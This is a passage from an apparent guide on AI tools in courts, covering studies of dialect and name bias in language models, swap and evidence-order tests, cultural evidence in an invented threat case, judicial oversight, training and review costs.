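A language model's decisions can also depend on how a person speaks. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning the speaker's race. The models had to convict or acquit a hypothetical defendant based only on the text. They convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English. In a separate test, they sentenced a murderer to death rather than life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard American English.

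Those models are now several generations old, and no court would decide a case from a few lines of text. But *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which Hofmann co-wrote, found that newer models also linked dialect speakers with unfavourable traits, such as being uneducated, and showed the same bias in decisions about those speakers. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them dialect text did.

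Neither study shows how the best models of late 2026 would summarise a witness statement. Changing names made little difference in the Los Angeles test of default judgments, but names and dialects are different signals, and little in those files depended on how anyone spoke. A court can check its own tool with a swap test, running the same file twice with only the dialect changed.

People mishear dialect too. In *Testifying while black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues played recordings of African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, who got something wrong in about 40% of the sentences. An adjudicator should therefore check a disputed sentence against the recording.

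### How much intent matters in different societies

Communities also differ in how much weight they give a wrongdoer's state of mind. Kupfer et al. describe a 2016 comparison of ten communities, in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies with dense kinship ties. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and anthropologists report that disputes there focus on actions and consequences. One explanation is that people gain less from working out each other's motives when kinship fixes most of their relationships. Another is that two groups can agree more easily on whether someone caused a death than on whether it was murder.

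These are differences of degree. In all ten communities, the weight given to intent varied with the situation. Kupfer et al. also mention the Turkana, an East African herding people, who openly discuss motives such as cowardice before punishing a cattle raider for desertion. Kupfer et al. warn against dividing the world into societies that consider a person's state of mind and societies that ignore it.

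Cultural differences do not change the legal test, but they can affect how the adjudicator reads the evidence. A witness who describes what happened but will not say why may be following the manners of his community, although a summary could easily describe him as evasive. Someone who apologises may be accepting responsibility for the harm without admitting that he intended it. The adjudicator should ask what the apology was for before treating it as a confession.

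The adjudicator's own background also matters. In experiments that Kupfer et al. review, people attributed more intent to political or racial outsiders than to members of their own group who had done the same thing. Strong American partisans also gave less weight to innocent explanations for outsiders' conduct. The participants were not judges deciding real cases, but an adjudicator who finds a foreign defendant's explanation strange should consider whether she would accept it from someone who shares her background.

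### Finding someone who knows

The parties are usually the easiest source of cultural knowledge to consult. In the invented case, the man can explain what he meant by the endearment, and his former partner can describe how he used it when they were together. Each has an interest in the outcome, so a point they agree on is stronger evidence than either account alone. As a defendant, the man may stay silent, and the adjudicator cannot hold that against him. The adjudicator would then rely on old messages, relatives or friends.

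A qualified interpreter can say what the words mean and whether they form a set phrase, but it is not the interpreter's job to say what the speaker intended. The interpreter should know the speaker's dialect, because someone fluent in standard Arabic may not know a Syrian endearment. The adjudicator should ask the interpreter to point out idioms, translate them literally and explain them. If the interpreter translates "may you bury me" as "I love you" without comment, the court won't know that the interpreter chose a non-literal translation.

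Some questions go beyond language, such as what it means in a certain community to wait outside a woman's workplace after a separation. These call for a cultural expert, such as an anthropologist who has worked in that community. Experts are slow and expensive, and a party who hires one will choose one who helps its case. An expert is most useful when asked how common a practice is, who would see it differently, and what would make it hostile. If an adjudicator asks only whether "people there" do this, the answer will be too broad to use.

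An AI system is best used to suggest possible meanings for one of these people to confirm or reject. The adjudicator can give it the original Arabic, without the charge or the English translation, and ask for every plausible reading, friendly and hostile, and the facts that would distinguish them. The system may miss a local meaning or invent one, so its list is not evidence. Its main advantage is that it can read large volumes of text. Nobody would pay an expert to read all 4,000 messages on the man's phone, but the system could pick out 30 phrases for an interpreter to check.

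### The risk of stereotyping

Critics of cultural evidence object that it can replace the person with a stereotype. If an expert testifies that men from the Levant speak passionately, the court may excuse a threat that it would punish in anyone else, or assume that every such man is volatile. The former partner may come from the same community and have found the messages as frightening as anyone would, and a general claim about "their culture" would then set aside her account. Jeff Ewert has made a related complaint about risk tools in *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, whose subtitle refers to "the Fallacy of Division", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member.

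Supporters of cultural evidence usually reply that leaving it out does not make a court neutral. The adjudicator would still interpret the messages through her own culture, and nobody could cross-examine her about it. The majority in *Ewert* made a similar point when it said that the prison system must stop assuming it is fair to treat all offenders the same way.

This reply is convincing when the question is what words mean. A court that refuses to hear about the endearment will misread the message. The reply is weaker when a party uses culture to explain conduct, because a general custom is much weaker evidence of one man's state of mind than of a word's meaning. Hart's evidence in *Ewert* suggests a sensible limit, since he described adopting a culture as a matter of degree. Cultural evidence can show that a reading is possible, but the adjudicator needs facts about these two people before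 she adopts it, such as where each of them grew up and which language they used together.

### What culture explains in the three messages

If the man's phone shows that he sent the same endearment 20 times during the relationship, that history and the interpreter's reading are together enough for the adjudicator to remove Wednesday's message from the evidence of threats.

The idiom does not explain the two angry messages. A defence expert might say that Monday's "You will regret leaving me" is a stock phrase in lovers' quarrels and that families in the man's home town expect a rejected partner to keep trying. If the man believed this, it strengthens his case on Monday's message, which was already doubtful.

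The expert's evidence about persistence helps him much less with Tuesday's message, "You can't hide from me", because he had already read her reply that he was frightening her. That reply is better evidence of what he knew than any general account of their culture. Unless the defence has evidence specific to the couple, the adjudicator could accept everything the expert said about persistence and still find that he was reckless on Tuesday.

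## Testing AI analysis for hidden bias

Suppose the AI summary in the invented case describes the man who sent the two angry messages as "menacing". The adjudicator reads the messages and finds the word defensible. If a man called Michael had sent the same messages, the tool might have written "distraught", which is also defensible. A systematic difference of this kind would be hidden bias, which nobody can see by reading one output.

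Reading a summary more carefully would not reveal bias, because every statement in it may match the record. *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, a 2026 psychology paper, observes that the evidence in a specific case is often ambiguous, and it separates people's ability to detect discrimination from their tendency to assume it. An adjudicator who suspects bias whenever a summary is hard on a foreign defendant will sometimes be right, but she is guessing. Detecting the bias requires comparing many outputs, which usually only the court administration can do.

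### Comparing two groups of cases

The obvious test is to compare results for different groups. Suppose an asylum authority's tool recommends granting 35% of claims from one group and 30% from another. The authority wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap (its significance level). The usual approximation is:

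cases needed = 7.85 × V ÷ gap²

The 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. V measures how much the results vary by chance. For two separate groups, it is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.4375. The gap is 0.05, so the authority needs about 1,370 cases in each group. An officer who decides 200 claims a year, half from each group, would take almost 14 years to reach that number.

Even a clear gap between groups would not prove bias. One group may have fled a more dangerous country or had better lawyers, and the authority would have to allow for every such difference before attributing the gap to the tool.

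### Why a swap test needs fewer files

A swap test avoids this problem by running the same file twice with one detail changed. Suppose changing the applicant's name turns a recommended grant into a refusal in 7% of files and a refusal into a grant in 2%. The gap is again five percentage points, but V is now roughly the share of files in which the output changed, or 0.09. The authority needs about 280 files, each run twice.

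Pairing helps because the strength of the claim is the same in both versions, so any change in the answer must come from the name or from chance. Chance plays a part because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, but it should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. In this example, 280 files would give about 20 changes against the second name and 6 in its favour, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a hundred tests.

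The number of files needed depends on how often the tool's output changes at all, which nobody knows in advance. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) discusses this problem for experiments that send matched job applicants to employers. If the output changed in 15% of files one way and 10% the other, the gap would still be five points, but the test would need about 780 files. A small trial run gives a rough estimate of how often the output changes.

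Even if the output changes in none of 280 files, the true rate of change could still be about 1%. In a system that decides 50,000 cases a year, that would be about 500 people.

### What a name swap leaves in the file

A name swap tests only the effect of the name. The person's address, school, employer and way of speaking stay in the file, so if the tool gives harsher output for people from one district, both versions will get the same harsh output. The swap also misses bias based on dialect, which can shift a model's decisions even when nobody mentions race.

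In the invented case, both versions would contain the mistranslated "I will bury you". The tool would report a death threat whether the message came from Michael or the real sender, so the swap test would not reveal the error. Only a separate check of the tool's accuracy on Arabic files could catch this kind of mistake.

A name can also suggest more than the tester intends, such as a person's age or class. Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, discuss how researchers can make sure that such signals mean what they want them to mean. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in hospital emergency triage, separates the signals by using several versions of each file:

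- The main version changes the patient's gender and first name together.
- Another changes the gender and pronouns but keeps the name.
- A third keeps the gender and replaces the name with one from the same racial group, such as Aaliyah for Keisha.
- A fourth removes the name and gender but keeps the age.

The third version is a useful control for a court. If replacing Keisha with Aaliyah changes the output as often as replacing Keisha with Emily, race is probably not the reason.

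Some files are unsuitable for this test. *EQUITRIAGE* excludes pregnancy and similar conditions from its gender swaps because the swapped patient would make no sense. In law, the unsuitable files are those in which the changed detail is legally relevant. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested language models on Chinese criminal cases and excluded crimes for which the changed detail could properly matter. For example, a defendant's occupation can be relevant to a charge of accepting bribes.

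### The Los Angeles name-swap test

Stanford researchers built a tool for checking debt-collection cases in Los Angeles and tested it for bias on 155 cases. They made eight versions of each case by replacing the defendant's name throughout the file with one that suggested an Asian, black, Hispanic or white woman or man. They then measured how often the tool assessed the legal requirements correctly.

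The largest average difference, between women's and men's names, was 0.0076, or less than one percentage point. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen limit. It ruled out average differences of more than 0.02. This is much better evidence than finding no significant difference, because a very small study would usually find none either.

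*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* suggests that factual questions, answered from quoted passages, probably leave less room for bias than requests for subjective opinions. Research on GPT-4.1, the model used in the Los Angeles tool, gives this some support. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave systematically more favourable answers for some racial and gender groups in a different set of decisions. Including race and gender moved its answers, up or down, by an average of 3.85 logits, which is enough to raise a 50% probability to about 98%. A model that shows no bias when finding a payment date may therefore still be biased when asked to make a decision.

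The Los Angeles result leaves some questions open. The tool could be equally accurate for both groups even if its mistakes helped the debt buyer when the defendant had a Hispanic name and helped the defendant when the name was white. The researchers also tested the tool without the staff who would use it, and they left addresses and spending patterns for later work.

### When the model gives an opinion

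In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as jurors in a fictional sexual assault trial. They used 24 versions of an eight-page transcript from an earlier experiment with people. The versions differed in the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the delay before the report. Each model judged each version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in all.

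The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for black ones. If a black defendant had an 18% chance of conviction, a white defendant in the same case would have about a 26% chance. People in the original experiment had also been harsher on white defendants. The models tended to treat white defendants as more typical sex offenders, which accounted for part of the difference. The odds of conviction were also 1.25 times as high for dentists as for landscapers. A court that looked only for harsher treatment of minorities or poorer defendants would have missed both effects. Courts should therefore count changes in both directions.

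The racial difference did not appear when the researchers showed a model two transcripts together and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. GPT-4o and o1 showed no bias, and Claude mostly declined to choose. Testers should therefore run each version in a separate session, because a model that can see both may behave differently than it would in an ordinary case.

Not every effect in such a test is bias. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by about 18. Several independent accusations can be good evidence, although most legal systems restrict how a court may use them. The court therefore has to decide before the test which details should affect the answer.

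*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) examines sympathy for victims and the halo effect, in which one impressive trait influences unrelated judgements. Liu gave five models short stories that differed in one detail and compared the results with earlier studies of people. The table shows the range across the models that gave usable answers.

| Detail changed | Effect on models | Effect on people |
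|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's tablet (rating of the student's character, out of 9) | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher | 0.5 points higher |
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious (damages) | About 1.6 to 3 times as much | 3 times as much |
| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist (sentence) | From 0.27 years shorter to 1.07 years longer | 0.67 years longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State instead of Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10) | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher | 1.5 points higher |

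The models favoured the victim at least as much as people did, but prestige usually influenced them less. These figures are rough, because Liu used one story for each effect and averaged about ten answers. One model's awards against the company ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Awards against a prestigious company may also be larger because it seems better able to pay. The victim effect is worth testing properly in threat cases, where a model might give the complainant's account more weight because the file calls her a victim before the court has decided whether a crime occurred.

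A larger study of newer models suggests that names may no longer be the main problem. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models pairs of invented cases from ten fields, including sentencing, hiring and finance. Swapping names or other signs of identity changed 2.2% of decisions, compared with 5.8% for changing the prestige of a source and 5.0% for rewording a fact without changing its meaning. Trivial edits, such as different punctuation, changed about 5%, so the effect of names was no larger than noise.

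The averages combine fields with very different results. Changing a source's prestige changed 22.6% of the finance decisions but only 2.8% of those in criminal justice. That is encouraging for courts, but each model was tested on only ten pairs for each combination of field and change. GPT-5.2 also changed its answers at a higher rate on cases built from real Florida defendants' records than all 11 models combined did on invented cases. A court should therefore test AI on the kind of files it handles, and vary an expert's university as well as the defendant's name.

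### The order of the evidence

The order in which a model reads the evidence can affect its answer, though it should not. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials each. In about half the trials the model gave only a final rating, and in the rest it also gave one after the first passage. The researchers compared the models with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

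| | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and people rated the defendant more likely to be guilty when they read the evidence of guilt last. The newer model was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o or the people, but asking it for an interim rating more than doubled the difference that order made. This matters for a court that has a tool assess a file in stages, such as rating the prosecution's statements before reading the defence's.

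The researchers also tested three instructions that might have reduced the effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the difference by 0.32 points, but this did not reliably help GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the difference by 0.39 points. No instruction removed the effect from either model, so a court cannot assume that a sensible-sounding prompt has removed it.

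The human results also matter for how the adjudicator reads the evidence. Forming a view before she opens the AI output protects her from anchoring on it, but if she commits to a view halfway through the evidence, whatever she reads last may sway her more. She should read all the evidence from both sides before forming a view.

These cases were short, and reversing the passages also changed their position in the prompt, which may itself affect a model's answer. Whether order or position caused the effect hardly matters to a court, because either way the answer depends on how someone assembled the file.

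### Consistent models can still be unfair

Supporters of AI in sentencing can point to its consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from 123 retired judges with those from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, so the study suggests that well-prompted models may sentence more accurately.

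A consistent tool treats like cases alike, and it also makes bias easier to find with a swap test, which changes a detail such as a party's ethnicity and checks whether the analysis changes. Because the tool's answers vary less at random, any difference is more likely to come from the changed detail. When a court corrects the tool, the correction applies to everyone whose case the tool analyses.

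The claim about accuracy is weaker. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 7 years differs from it by one year, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, but nothing shows that 7 years is just. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. If most judges are too harsh on one group, their average will be too harsh, and a model that matches it will repeat the mistake.

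Hu and colleagues asked language models to sentence defendants in 1,100 Chinese cases, changing one of 65 details at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the court broadcast the trial. Testing that many details will produce some statistically significant differences by chance, but 14 of the 15 models, run on their least random setting, showed more than chance would produce. Where a defendant's sex made a difference, the models were generally more lenient with women, and where household registration did, they tended to be harsher on people from rural areas. Earlier research had found similar patterns among human judges.

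The more consistent models showed bias on more of the details, probably because randomness hides bias in the others. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and none is recent, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems. Even so, a tool can be consistent and still unfair, for example if it adds six months to every rural defendant's sentence. Its bias can also affect everyone in the court system that uses it, rather than only the people who come before one judge.

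### A testing routine for courts

A court can run swap and order tests on closed cases before it adopts a tool. The files should resemble those the tool will handle, and the court should keep them in a secure system because they contain personal information. The routine has six steps:

1. Choose the attributes to test. These should include race, sex, religion and nationality, along with clues such as address and dialect, and details such as an expert's university. The court should also decide what counts as a changed output. For a summary, this could be whether it calls a message a threat or a witness evasive, as scored by readers who do not know which version they have.
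2. Swap one attribute at a time, and run each version in a new session. Someone should check that the altered file still makes sense, since a man with a new name may still have a brother with the old surname.
3. Reorder the evidence, so that the tool reads the prosecution's material first in one version and the defence's first in the other.
4. Repeat some files without changing anything, to learn how often the output changes by chance.
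5. Record the model's version, the exact instruction, both outputs and the number of changes in each direction.
6. Retest when the supplier changes the model, when the court changes the instruction, or when the tool starts to handle a new kind of case.

The last step is easy to neglect because a new model is usually better. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o on evidence order, but the instruction to justify its rating made GPT-5.2 worse and had no reliable effect on GPT-4o. A supplier could therefore improve the model and unknowingly make a harmless instruction harmful.

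A court that tests 20 attributes at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the tool is fair, so the court should confirm any failure on new files. A tool that passes every swap test can still be unfair in another sense, because its error rates can differ between groups with different base rates.

### What to do when a test fails

If a second set of files confirms the failure, the court should stop using the tool for that task and choose a remedy that suits the attribute involved. The court may be able to keep the tool for other tasks, since a tool that describes foreign defendants unfairly may still put their messages in the correct order.

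The simplest remedy is to remove names and other personal details from the file before giving it to the model, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* supports this. It works best when those details are irrelevant to the question. In the invented case, the tool would be less likely to recognise the endearment if the court removed the fact that the man spoke Levantine Arabic. The court could remove his name but keep his dialect in the file.

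Another remedy is to have the model extract the facts and let a fixed rule make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty found that this reduced the share of changed decisions in seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. But for GPT-5.2 the share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. The method suits questions such as whether a claim is out of time, but is a poor fit for intent, because no fixed rule can weigh everything that bears on what a man realised when he sent a message.

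If the order of the evidence changes the output, the court can run both orders and show the adjudicator both results. If the results differ, she should ignore the tool's conclusion and go back to the evidence. Whatever remedy the court chooses, it has to repeat the test on files it did not use to develop the remedy.

The court should also identify the cases it has already decided in which an adjudicator saw the tool's output, tell the parties, and rerun the files several times with the attribute changed. If the output changes repeatedly in one person's file, that person has good evidence that the tool treated them differently, though the adjudicator may still have reached her decision for other reasons.

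How much the pattern alone would help that person depends on the law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court required a defendant who relied on statistics about racial bias to show purposeful discrimination in his own case. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants use statistical evidence of systemic racial bias to challenge a conviction or sentence. A failed swap test would probably be more useful to a defendant in California than to one in a court that follows *McCleskey*, because a tool can treat people differently without anyone intending it.

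## The skills, time and records that checking needs

Few people can do every check that an AI summary may need. A judge who reads no Arabic cannot confirm what the endearment in the invented case means, and an interpreter who can may not know what recklessness means in law. Neither is likely to know how to run a swap test on 280 files. A court therefore has to decide who does each check, give them time, and keep a record that lets others see whether they did it.

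### Four competences

A reviewer who knows the law and the case record can catch invented precedents, misread rulings and facts that are not in the file. Judges and their clerks already have this knowledge, but experts can still accept bad advice on their own subject. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

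Knowing the tool's limits helps reviewers catch errors that look like good work. One federal judge in the Northwestern survey recalled a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo were fake, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). An adjudicator also needs to know what input her court's tool uses, including whether it works from machine translations.

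Some knowledge of statistics protects the adjudicator from figures that are true but misleading. In the Los Angeles test of default judgments, students with the AI tool made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance at the time the lender wrote it off. A supplier could honestly advertise that figure, but accuracy rose from 86% to 95%, mostly because the students raised fewer false alarms, and they caught only one more real defect. The adjudicator doesn't have to calculate this, but she should ask how many cases a test covered and which kind of mistake became rarer.

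The hardest skill to teach is recognising when a cultural question needs outside help, because the reviewer may not notice that there is a question. A reviewer with this skill can catch an endearment whose meaning has been reversed, or a "brother" who is really a cousin. Warning signs include a phrase that doesn't fit the messages around it and an explanation that seems absurd to the reviewer but not to the witness. Because a bad translation can look normal, it is safer to require an interpreter to check every translated sentence that could change the outcome than to rely on the reviewer's instinct.

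### What training exists and what it achieves

In a 2023 survey cited in UNESCO's (2024) draft guidelines for courts, 44% of judges, lawyers and other legal professionals had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI.

Newer American figures are better but still low. In the Northwestern survey, 38.9% of federal judges recalled court administrators offering AI training, and another 15.7% were unsure whether anyone had offered it. Of those who recalled an offer, 73.8% attended, or about 29% of all respondents. Training is apparently voluntary in state courts too. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that required judges to train in using AI (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*).

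The best evidence on the effect of training comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. Another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models.

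Judges who had the assistant with the targeted training used it four times as much as those who had it with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to detect. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, an estimated 6.3% more at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly.

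This is good evidence that training can steer judges towards tasks they can check, but it doesn't show that they became better at checking. The researchers measured quality by appeals, readability, length and a language model's assessment. A judgment that relied on a mistranslation could do well on all of these, since a party who doesn't know about the error has no reason to appeal over it.

The law students in Los Angeles practised on acceptable and defective cases during their 80 minutes of training. Both groups had the same training, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. A court could measure the effect of training fairly cheaply by planting known errors in closed files, such as a missing page or a translation that reverses the original meaning, and counting how many its judges catch before and after training.

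### Why judges cannot be the only overseers

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) argues that overseeing high-risk AI systems in courts is too big a task for judges alone. The judges who use these systems will be the obvious candidates when the EU's AI Act requires courts to appoint overseers. As judges "in the loop", they would review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. Banks reaches her conclusion after examining the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this work.

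Other evidence supports her on all four points. Judges' main responsibility is to the parties in front of them, and testing software takes time away from those parties. Few judges have the skills to design a bias test. Their motivation can also be weak, because people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right, as EDPS points out. Judges whose bias leads them to accept advice mainly when it suits their existing view will feel that they are thinking independently.

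Even an ideal judge could miss hidden bias, because she sees one file at a time and the bias shows up only across many. Judges may also oversee the same tool in different ways. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, the outline of a doctoral project at two Dutch universities, warns that this could lead to unequal treatment of litigants and undo any consistency gained from automation.

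Banks still wants judges to take part in oversight, but in a different way, which she argues would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) makes a related case for dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may not fully control the systems they use. Such a body could include judges, a statistician and an interpreter. It could compare results from every courtroom, which no single judge can do.

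The body would also need the power to stop a tool. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

An oversight body cannot replace the judge's own check of each file. The stronger reading of Banks's argument is that courts need both, and that a judge's signature is not evidence that anyone has tested the tool.

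### The objection from judicial independence

Outside monitoring could threaten judicial independence. If a ministry knew how often each judge overrode a risk score, it could pressure those who did so most. A judge hoping for promotion might start agreeing with the tool to look reliable. In 2019, a similar worry led France to make it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional conduct.

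One reply is that the oversight body can monitor the tool instead of the judge. It can run swap tests on closed files and check a sample of summaries without asking who decided the cases. Supporters of monitoring can also argue that judicial independence means freedom from any improper influence, including a supplier's. If a hidden instruction makes every draft a little harsher, judges are less independent than they think, so someone has to check for such instructions.

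Monitoring only the tool would miss a judge who accepts every summary unread, though her override rate might be a warning sign. A reasonable compromise is to show each judge her own figures privately, let only other judges see them, and not use the figures in decisions about pay and promotion. In a court with four judges, removing names would do little to hide who each judge is, so small courts should pool their results. These safeguards answer most of the objection to keeping such records, though they would not satisfy someone who thinks any record of a judge's habits is dangerous.

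### Dividing the work

The adjudicator should keep the work that depends on her legal authority. She reads the disputed statements in full, decides which facts matter, makes the finding on intent and writes the reasons. She cannot do the work of an interpreter or an expert, but she decides when to call one.

Her staff can open each cited authority, match facts to the pages that support them, and list the documents that a summary leaves out. They should tell her whenever they use AI, and a clerk who used it to write a draft should not be the only person to check it.

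The court administration chooses the tools, tests them, writes the standard instructions and pays for interpreters. UNESCO's draft guidelines asked courts to assess a system's likely effect on people's rights before using it, and to let the public comment on the assessment. In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026), a California judge argues that the quality of AI help should not depend on how well each judge can prompt a chatbot. She prefers shared tools that check the same requirements for everyone. She accepts that a mistake in a court-wide tool would recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. This makes the administration's testing more important.

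Someone in the administration also has to keep the tool up to date with the law. The Stanford researchers who built the Los Angeles tool warn that legal requirements are harder to change once they are written into software. Several Los Angeles judges were already considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which, if adopted, would require updating the software.

The supplier should provide error rates for the languages and types of case the court handles, and tell the court before changing the model. Schwartz wants a court to be able to see what the system reviewed, which rule it applied and why it did or did not flag an issue. The supplier has to build this record into the system, because a judge cannot reconstruct it afterwards. Since the supplier has an interest in good results, the court should run the acceptance tests itself.

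### What careful review costs

Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year and have about four minutes for each. The table shows how many hours different levels of care would take, assuming a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on files. The student times are estimated from the average time students spent on each of the seven legal requirements.

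| Time for each request | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (court staff now) | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 4.3 minutes (students with the AI tool) | 2,150 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 minutes (students without it) | 2,900 | 1.9 |
| 10 minutes (the students' limit) | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| 14.1 minutes (trained assistants in the audit) | 7,050 | 4.7 |

If the court promised careful human review of every AI recommendation but added no staff, its reviewers would have four minutes per file. The average file has about 55 pages, so they would have just over four seconds a page. Spending ten minutes on each file would take 3,000 more hours a year, or two more full-time reviewers, which seems affordable for the largest trial court in the United States. Some cases would still be doubtful. The trained assistants spent 14 minutes on a file, and pairs of them disagreed about the last payment in 12% of cases.

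The AI tool would help, since students who used it needed only slightly more time than staff have now. It saved 30% to 34% of the time on the four requirements that involved searching several pages for specific facts, but only 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. The 18% saving could have been due to chance. A finding of intent takes more reasoning still, so a court would probably save less time on it.

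In the experiment, when a student ran out of time, the website recorded any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Something similar happens in a court when a reviewer leaves the AI system's answer in place because she has no time to look at the evidence.

A court that cannot add staff hours can still check some requests for longer by spending less time on the others. In Los Angeles, staff could spend three minutes on each of 27,000 requests and 13 minutes on each of the other 3,000, for the same total of 2,000 hours. Most of the 3,000 would be requests that the tool had flagged. Staff should choose a few hundred at random from those it had not flagged, because otherwise requests with defects that the tool missed would never get the longer check.

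In February 2026, half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles also began testing Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. The court compares the tool's help to that of research attorneys and clerks, and requires the judges to review and edit each draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that even a clerk's draft greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. Requiring edits doesn't fully answer his objection, because a judge can improve a ruling's wording without reconsidering the result. A better requirement would specify which documents the judge must read before opening the draft, and how much time the court has set aside for that reading.

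Cases about intent take much longer to check than debt cases. In the invented case, reading all 4,000 messages on the man's phone at five seconds each would take about five and a half hours, before an interpreter had checked anything. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the Pakistani assistant saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, mainly because judges resolved more cases. A court could use some of the time AI saves to have judges check more of its output, and accept a smaller increase in decisions.

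### A record that someone else can check

Matthewman (2026), an American judge, imagines another judge learning that an order she has already entered contains case citations that AI made up. She would need to know at once who had used which tool, and what else in the order came from it. An appeal court or an auditor would need the same information, along with evidence of what she had checked.

The record for the invented case might look like this:

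| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Tools and versions | Translation tool, version 8.0. Summary tool, version 3.1. Staff ran both on 4 May. |
| Input | The translation tool received the three Arabic messages. The summary tool received only the English translations, with the instruction "Summarise these messages and note any threats." |
| Output | Full copies of the translations and the summary, which lists the third message as a death threat: "I will bury you." |
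| Order of work | The adjudicator read the summary before she read the messages. |
| Verified | A clerk checked the dates and senders against the phone data. An interpreter of Levantine Arabic translated all three messages without seeing the English. A word search of the 4,000 messages found 20 earlier uses of the endearment. |
| Rejected, and why | "I will bury you" and the label "death threat". The Arabic means "may you bury me". |
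| Not checked | Most of the other messages on the phone. |
| Reasons on intent | Monday: there is reasonable doubt that he was aware she could take the message as a threat of violence. Tuesday: the message conveyed such a threat. He had read her reply that he was frightening her, then wrote that he was outside her work and that she could not hide. He was reckless. |
| Reasons on context | Wednesday's message is a common endearment that he had often sent her. The adjudicator gave it no weight as a threat and reconsidered the other two messages without it. |

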